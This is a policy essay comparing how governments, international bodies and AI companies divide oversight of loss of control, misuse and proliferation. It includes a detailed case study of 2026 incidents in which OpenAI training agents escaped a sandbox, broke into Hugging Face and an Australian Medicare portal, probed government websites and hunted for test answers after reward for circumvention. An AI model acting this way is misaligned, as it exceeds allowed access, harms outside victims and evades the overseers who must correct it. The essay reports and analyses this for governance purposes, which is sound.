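Nuclear weapons risk has a separate tester because the relevant information is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the US arsenal, has examined Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The agency and Anthropic also built an automatic filter that told harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

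The strongest legal powers apply to proliferation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports, and it can fine companies and refer cases for prosecution. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $235 million, more than 20 times CAISI's limit, although that sum covers every kind of sensitive export. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The bureau therefore controls exports of the chips used to train models but has no comparable rule for the finished models.

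Even the chip controls have loosened. The president has allowed companies to sell more advanced chips to China if the US government gets a share of the revenue, according to Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*. This gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, a conflict of interest similar to the one at the Minerals Management Service.

#### California's single channel

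In California, one state office does part of the work that the federal government divides among agencies. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

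The law counts theft of weights, loss of control and harm from catastrophic misuse as reportable incidents, and developers report all three to the same office. But theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe. If engineers find a copy of their model on an unknown server and nobody has been hurt, they may have nothing to report unless they already know that the model deceived them.

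A White House proposal would have Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory bodies, as summarized in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It was still only a proposal in July 2026.

### The White House accord

The federal government's answer to the agent intrusions of 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September the president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

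1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes hacking, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
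4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

In the first layer, the same auditor and directors deal with both misuse and misalignment. Mascellino does not list chip smuggling or the theft of weights among the risks, though a company could hardly protect against hacking in general without protecting its own weights.

Under the accord, the companies set the detailed rules and arrange the audits, and their own directors judge the results. The accord adds no regulatory requirements, and the president told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding" and that its text refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while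 the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Even a voluntary audit can be useful, because a board that receives a written warning from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim later that it did not know. But a company that ignored the warning would not break any of the accord's rules, and outsiders might never hear of it.

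### The European Union

The EU comes closest to having one overseer. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, employs more than 125 people and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the US set in 2023.

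A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation of people. The code addresses model proliferation separately, by requiring developers to protect a model's weights from outsiders, employees and the model itself until they publish the weights. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act binds both companies.

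The code applies a single reporting rule to one of the boundary cases that are difficult for separate agencies. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and this expressly includes the copying of model weights out of the company, whether by a thief or by the model itself.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has none of these powers, but it has deeper testing experience. The AI Office has had to buy some of its own expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, so the Office holds the powers for all of these risks but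 hires specialists for each.

The EU AI Act leaves gaps in oversight. It excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market. A model that an American company uses only internally may therefore fall outside them, even though a loss of control could begin during internal use. National governments also remain responsible for export licensing and criminal investigations.

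### China

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but it mainly regulates the content they produce. Companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content. The accompanying technical standard calls for banks of test questions, including some that the model should refuse to answer, and the model passes this part if it refuses at least 95% of those. Many of the questions concern political and other forbidden content.

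These rules exempt organizations that build or use a model without offering it to the public. Like the EU's rules, they can therefore fail to cover an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network.

The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, was written by a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It covers the risks that AI helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, that it escapes human control, and that open models spread defects or make crime easier. Although the framework addresses these risks together, it is advisory and gives no agency the duty to prevent a loss of control.

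In China, the police handle crimes committed with AI, and the Ministry of Commerce licenses sensitive exports. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. An agency that wanted to restrict the release of a dangerous Chinese model's weights would therefore be working against its government's foreign policy.

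China also has an AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as its counterpart to bodies such as AISI. It is a network of universities and research institutes with no regulatory powers.

The table compares the main national and regional bodies. Figures are approximate.

| Body | Main powers | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Tests by agreement with companies | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
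| CAISI (US) | Tests by agreement with companies | No separate figure | Up to $10 million |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Refuses exports, fines companies | 500–600 | $235 million for all controlled goods |
| AI Office (EU) | Demands information, tests, restricts models; the Commission can fine | More than 125 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Registers services, orders changes, penalizes companies | No public figure | No public figure |

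The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is far larger than any of the AI bodies in the table. Dividing AISI's or CAISI's staff among three institutions would leave each with very few people.

### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the only UN body devoted to assessing AI, has no power over anyone. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel summarizes published research once a year and must not prescribe policy. It can consider all three risks together, but not in the military field.

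Such a panel can help governments agree on the dangers, which they would need to do before negotiating a treaty. It cannot inspect a laboratory or demand unpublished evidence, and the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, opposed its membership.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

At a summit in Washington in the week of 24 September 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries' first official talks devoted to AI during President Trump's second term were planned for mid-September under the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Roytburg confirms that a first round had taken place by 24 September.

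The governments announced this in almost the same words, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House text refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had also announced that both sides would use its new term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

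Neither text limits the US-China channel to one risk. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. A broad mandate helps when an incident could be either misalignment or misuse, because neither country has to classify it before sending a warning.

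The breadth also leaves a lot undecided. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to warrant a warning or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 is more specific on both points.

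Without a threshold, officials may hesitate to send a warning that embarrasses their own country. On the US side, the Treasury leads the talks, CAISI tests models and the Bureau of Industry and Security watches chips, so an urgent alert may have to pass through several departments before it reaches someone who can interpret it.

A channel for warnings would work best when both countries face the same danger, such as an agent that attacks systems in each of them. It would be much less useful when one country steals a model's weights from the other, because the government that stole them would not report it and the other might prefer to hide how it came to suspect the theft.

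The US and Chinese governments share an interest in keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Bessent had earlier mentioned talks on a "protocol" for this purpose, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper describes a simple but formal system for notifying each other of incidents as relatively achievable. Chips are a harder subject because US export controls are largely meant to keep them from China.

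After a further summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), so neither side has anything to verify.

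### How companies divide the risks

Because public bodies have little authority over loss of control, much depends on the companies' own arrangements. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

AI companies' frameworks separate misuse from misalignment in different ways. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, and takes a separate approach to misalignment, which it describes as exploratory. xAI's August 2025 framework is organized around malicious use and loss of control.

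OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sorts risks by capability, tracking biological and chemical capability, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. When a model reaches a threshold, the company considers protections against malicious users, protections against a misaligned model, and security for the weights. This makes it easier to use one test result for several risks, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability. But misalignment gets less attention when it doesn't come with one of the tracked capabilities. OpenAI lists concerns such as deliberate underperformance in tests as research topics, with no fixed thresholds.

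Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, covers the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. It also covers sabotage by the company's own models and the automation of AI research, both of which bear on loss of control. All these frameworks treat the spread of model weights mainly as a security problem.

#### OpenAI's changing teams

Companies can also reorganize much faster than governments. OpenAI has divided the work in several ways in three years. In 2023 it replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on safety assessments of new models. This was close to a division by risk, since Superalignment worked on misalignment while Preparedness mostly tested for capabilities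 that could do great harm.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and later closed a team that advised on readiness for more general AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the mission alignment team closed in early 2026 and its seven employees moved to other teams. Despite its name, this team promoted the company's mission to benefit humanity, so its closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's work on misaligned models.

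OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company's Preparedness team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said it has research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

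Although the two accounts conflict, both say that separate people are responsible for separate kinds of capability. TNW warned that no single team might have the whole picture, but it also acknowledged that engineers might not act on a central team's warnings. If all the leaders report to Jain, Jain's office should have the whole picture. A single agency with specialized departments has the same structure, and it has the weakness that Japan's nuclear regulator discovered, where information stopped before it reached the top.

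OpenAI did not mention a leader for misalignment in its reply. The company still has alignment researchers, and it moved its safety work into its research division in July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI, a subject closely related to loss of control. An outside inspector would still want to know who can stop a model because of misalignment alone.

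Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about a dangerous model, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. This does not quite support TNW's suggestion that the old team had owned the decision to hold such a model back. In early August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, but it did not disclose who made the decision. It is therefore unclear whether the reorganization made OpenAI less able to hold back a dangerous model.

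Anthropic also divides its safety work among separate teams. One acts against harmful use by customers, another tests for dangerous capabilities, and others study alignment and how models work internally. Employees can move between teams, and all of them work for managers who also want to release the product. None of these companies' teams is an oversight institution, however well it performs.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

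Outside evaluators now have more direct access to evidence on loss of control than most government officials do, but that access depends on contracts and company decisions.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

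OpenAI chose a wider and shallower arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
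| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Right to publish | No company veto over METR's reports; narrower rights for others | Independent publication |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Broad access matters most when nobody knows where a problem lies. An evaluator allowed to see only one model's test results will not find a badly designed scoring rule in another team's training run. OpenAI's arrangement has a different advantage, because four organizations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, unless they all depend on the same company logs.

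Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer withhold important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, since publishing such details could contribute to proliferation. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment without seeing that evidence. A government overseer could receive the full text and keep it secret, but no such overseer in the United States has a general right to it.

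METR has also shown that it can criticize its host. In November it published a finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR can publish a warning or leave, but it cannot make either company act on its findings, whereas a resident bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change.

Another reason the evaluators leave misuse largely to others is their expertise. METR mainly studies what AI agents can do by themselves, Apollo Research studies deception by models, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine models' behavior and inner workings. Governments are better placed to test for weapons knowledge because they hold the relevant secrets. This has led to a rough, unplanned division in which nonprofits and a private company watch for misalignment and state laboratories do most of the outside testing for misuse.

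### Where the risks are joined, split or unassigned

| Place | Loss of control | Misuse | Proliferation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI tests and funds research | AISI tests; police investigate | Trade officials license exports; nobody inspects weight security | Testing joined, enforcement split |
| US federal government | No responsible agency; companies promise audits | CAISI and the nuclear security agency test; police investigate | Bureau of Industry and Security controls chips; weights have no equivalent | Split; loss of control unassigned |
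| California | Emergency office receives reports | Same office | Same office, but only for thefts that lead to injury | Reporting joined |
| EU | AI Office | AI Office; national police | AI Office for weight security; member states for exports | Mostly joined |
| China | Voluntary framework | Cyberspace Administration; police | Commerce ministry for exports; open weights encouraged | Joined on paper, split in practice; loss of control unassigned |
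| UN panel | Summarizes research | Summarizes research | Summarizes research | Joined, without powers |
| US–China channel | Serious incidents, undefined | Serious incidents, undefined | Serious incidents, undefined; chips disputed | Joined; thresholds and staff not announced |
| OpenAI | Alignment researchers; leader for self-improvement | Leaders for hacking and for biological and chemical risks | Security controls | Split by capability under one head of safety |
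| Anthropic | Alignment teams; METR staff with broad access | Separate teams for testing and customer misuse | Security controls | Split by team under one policy |

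## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusions and who was responsible for them

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing went beyond their assigned tasks and reached systems outside the company. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. They also probed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI made and ran the agents, but it was much less clear who had to notice the intrusions, warn the victims and decide what to stop.

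### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and turned off some of the models' usual protections to see their full ability. The agents got out of the environment and looked for the test answers. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

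OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
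| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and contains it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it | It has also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
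| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |

No US law clearly required that last step. California's reporting law did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured. It also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

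The FBI knew of the break-in before OpenAI realized it was involved, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that the bureau declined to comment. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles cybersecurity for the Australian government, published a notice about the case. The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

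OpenAI itself decided what to shut down. By 23 July it reported that it had ended all work involving the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training related to the prototype. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. OpenAI (2026) also announced that a committee of its board was overseeing the review and that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behavior. Two independent research firms published reports on the break-in on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

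The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also analyzed the break-in. Its brief of 21 September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the case one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it noted that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones.

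### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine. It retrieved both public and non-public files, but investigators have found no evidence that it saw personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that news of the breach spread slowly.

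| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal, and the national cyber center learns of it | 88 |
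| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that collects security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff handled it like any other tip by checking whether the portal had the weakness. That was a sensible first step, but an agent had already used the weakness twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI's email did say that one of its models had found the way in, but a reader trained to look for software flaws could still miss the more important news that an American company had lost control of an agent.

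Prime Minister Albanese called the incident unacceptable and criticized both the delay and the choice of mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He also complained directly to Altman, and three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government ordered an urgent review, asked for advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police, and said the incident would shape its planned AI law. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks before the Signals Directorate published its notice on Hugging Face in July, but the government did not know this when the notice came out.

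### The US government websites

Outside researchers discovered much of the agents' activity on US government websites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used data from a Portuguese web archive and a website-scanning service. The researchers found that agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site on 17 June, including a crude hacking attempt that failed. They told the department about this 100 days later, on 25 September, and it replied that it had seen no effect on its services.

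On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed two SEC websites and data from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. OpenAI said the information was public and that it had found no sign of a compromise at the SEC, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) describes the access as unauthorized and reports that the agencies said no private data was exposed. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can break a website's rules while collecting public information.

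Each agency was responsible only for its own site. Cable and colleagues found similar activity at the White House, the Departments of War and Justice, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and several state governments. An official who saw odd traffic on one of these sites would have had little reason to suspect a pattern. More generally, the UN panel wrote that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern.

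Some cases still have no confirmed source. Library and Archives Canada received 899 suspicious requests in late May and early June. The researchers found them consistent with other OpenAI activity but would not confidently attribute them to the company.

### Four views of the same event

An official's first questions about an intrusion depend largely on what kind of event the official's agency exists to handle.

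| View | First questions | Likely first request |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Who gained access without permission, and did anyone intend it? | Suspects' accounts and seized computers |
| Data breach | Whose data did the intruder see, and who needs a warning? | A list of affected files and people |
| Product failure | Is the product defective, and should the maker withdraw it? | Test results and safety features |
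| Loss-of-control warning | Why did the agents do this, could anyone stop them, and would stronger ones do it again? | Training records, agent logs and missed alerts |

The Hugging Face break-in was at first treated as a suspected crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same things on purpose, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a violation of the main US anti-hacking law. But that law punishes intentional access, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said after talking to OpenAI that there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A civil case may have a better chance than a prosecution. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen,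 2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law.

The data-breach view fits Hugging Face quite well, since the agents took credentials and private code, but it fits the other events poorly. An agency looking for exposed personal records would find none at the SEC and none so far at Medicare, and could close both cases within days. Yet the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task and no instruction to hack anything, so its conduct is a more worrying sign of misalignment than that of agents in a hacking test.

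Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode compared OpenAI to a food company whose lettuce might have made people ill. The food company had withdrawn its lettuce while the authorities investigated, whereas Calvin said OpenAI couldn't say how to prevent another escape. The comparison is difficult for a product regulator to apply, because the prototype behind most of the activity was never for sale. The regulator could examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which was sold to the public. OpenAI reports that the standard settings of its public service can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it during this test. That is good evidence about the product but weak evidence about the next prototype, which the company will again test with protections off.

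An investigator who treated the break-in as a loss-of-control warning would have asked how the agents were trained and tested, which a police officer or a privacy regulator would have had no obvious reason to do. OpenAI found that agents' attempts to get around their limits had become more common over part of a training run, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded these attempts. It also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. This suggests that the agents looked for other ways to succeed because they couldn't solve these tasks honestly.

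### Why nobody could tell at first

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company could not say which model the attacker had used, but that it might have been a commercial model whose protections someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Either would have been a case of misuse, but neither explanation was correct. However, Delangue said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

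It was still reasonable to assume misuse. Suppose human attackers are behind 95% of break-ins by AI agents, and the other 5% come from agents that nobody told to attack an outside company. If unusual sophistication is five times as likely in the second group, a sophisticated break-in has only about a 21% chance of belonging to that group, up from 5%. An investigator with no other evidence should look for a criminal first, without ruling out that the agent acted on its own.

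Investigators can tell from the logs of a break-in what the intruder did, but not whether a person wanted it done. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the matter on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they were the ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could be confident from its own evidence alone, and they compared it only because OpenAI happened to get a new alert the day before.

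The wrong guess about the attacker's identity mattered because only OpenAI could switch the agents off. Hugging Face could fix its security weaknesses and change its passwords without knowing who the attacker was, and it did so quickly. But on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, agents were still taking unauthorized actions inside OpenAI's own systems.

Protections against misuse also slowed the response to this loss of control. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models refused, because a log full of attack commands looks the same whether a criminal or an investigator submits it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves. Freely available models like this one worry people concerned with proliferation, but here it helped to fix the problem. An office responsible for only one of misuse,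 loss of control and proliferation would probably not have foreseen this.

### Divided responsibility or no duty to report

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are the best evidence that responsibility was too divided. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and others investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. But in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were messaging one another, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's explanation is that such behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

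An incident on a German wiki shows how much OpenAI's disclosure depended on how it classified an incident. OpenAI's agents made their first edit there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the edits, according to SiliconANGLE. Visits that looked human came from OpenAI's own network on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at the company knew by then. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only after outsiders had exposed it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* attributes the difference to OpenAI treating Hugging Face as a security incident, which it disclosed within a day, and the wiki as an example of misalignment.

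Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. That practice was defensible while misaligned models caused damage only inside a laboratory, but by the summer of 2026 they were causing damage on other people's computers.

The Medicare case points more to the lack of a duty. News of the breach took 92 days to reach Australia's cyber coordinator, and that delay had three parts.

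| Stage | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 | 59% |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | At least 29 | 32% |
| The news passed through Australian agencies | About 9 | 10% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding. A duty to report could have shortened the second stage. A 15-day limit like California's would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Divided responsibility inside the Australian government explains at most the final nine days, and part of that time went to checking a technical claim that somebody had to check anyway.

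Neither reading explains the longest stage, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company can't report what it doesn't know about, and a reporting law might even discourage it from looking unless the law also required it to monitor its agents. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs was basic monitoring and that it was unclear why leading laboratories did not do it.

The lack of a legal duty can't be the full explanation either, because OpenAI had no clear US duty to disclose its role at Hugging Face but did so within a day of finding out. It had a strong incentive, since the victim had already gone public and called the police. The wiki's moderators had no publicity or police involvement to put similar pressure on OpenAI. Where no law specifies which incidents a company must disclose, the company decides based on how it classifies them. OpenAI classified the wiki incident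 as misalignment, which led it to publish research instead of contacting the moderators.

I think the lack of a duty therefore better explains the delays after OpenAI knew, while divided responsibility better explains why it missed the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. But responsibility was divided between teams at one company, under the same management, which gives little direct support to the claim that governments had split oversight among too many institutions. No government agency had the case before 16 July, so none could have lost it in a handover.

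A less charitable explanation of the missed warnings is that some of the people responsible knew monitoring was weak and accepted it. Görgen, citing the New York Times, writes that OpenAI employees had told managers months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during tests, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this account is right, a clearer division of labor would not have helped much.

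OpenAI deserves credit for several things. It voluntarily published a timeline that shows its own staff overlooking alerts. It found the Medicare breach by searching back through billions of runs, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have done. Within a day of finding the software flaw its agents had used in early July, it reported the flaw to the supplier. As the company says, some of the signals look obvious only in hindsight. Its defense is weakest for the 29 days in August and September, because by then Hugging Face had shown everyone what such agents could do.

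Europe's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In the United States, however, none of the transparency laws passed so far would cover such events, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026). OpenAI was preparing a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment incidents, but Johnston thought expanding the laws would be a more durable solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen its law.

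OpenAI is rewriting its internal procedures. Its plan sets out which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or isolate a system. This would address the confusion of June and July fairly directly. The plan also covers warning affected outsiders, but only where OpenAI considers it "appropriate".

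## Ways to join or divide AI oversight

OpenAI can decide for itself when to warn outsiders about a runaway agent, partly because no US federal agency has a clear duty to oversee loss of control. A government could fill such a gap by making one agency responsible for all three AI risks or by creating an agency for each. It could also set up departments inside one agency, or keep separate authorities that share testers, incident reports and data.

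Five tests help in choosing between these designs. An overseer must have access to evidence, keep working on risks that rarely cause visible harm, deal quickly with boundary cases, and keep secrets. An international body also needs states willing to join, whereas a national agency can rely on the law.

### Four national designs

A single agency with pooled staff can start investigating an event before anyone classifies it as misalignment or misuse. A duty officer opens one file for each report and picks a team to suit it, perhaps a specialist in AI training, a former detective and an expert in network intrusion. The team gathers the evidence, and the head of the agency decides what orders to issue.

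Several works in Hatz's review propose a single external overseer for AI with deep technical expertise of its own. Scholars often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models. Under some proposals, private firms could audit a company's management and security under public supervision, while the public body would keep the safety-critical tests of models. A single overseer could still have separate departments, so these proposals do not settle whether the same staff should handle both misalignment and misuse.

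If each risk has its own agency, a company that discovers an incident has to choose which one to call. That agency then decides whether the case falls within its mandate. If not, it transfers the file to the other agency, which may have to request the same logs again under its own law.

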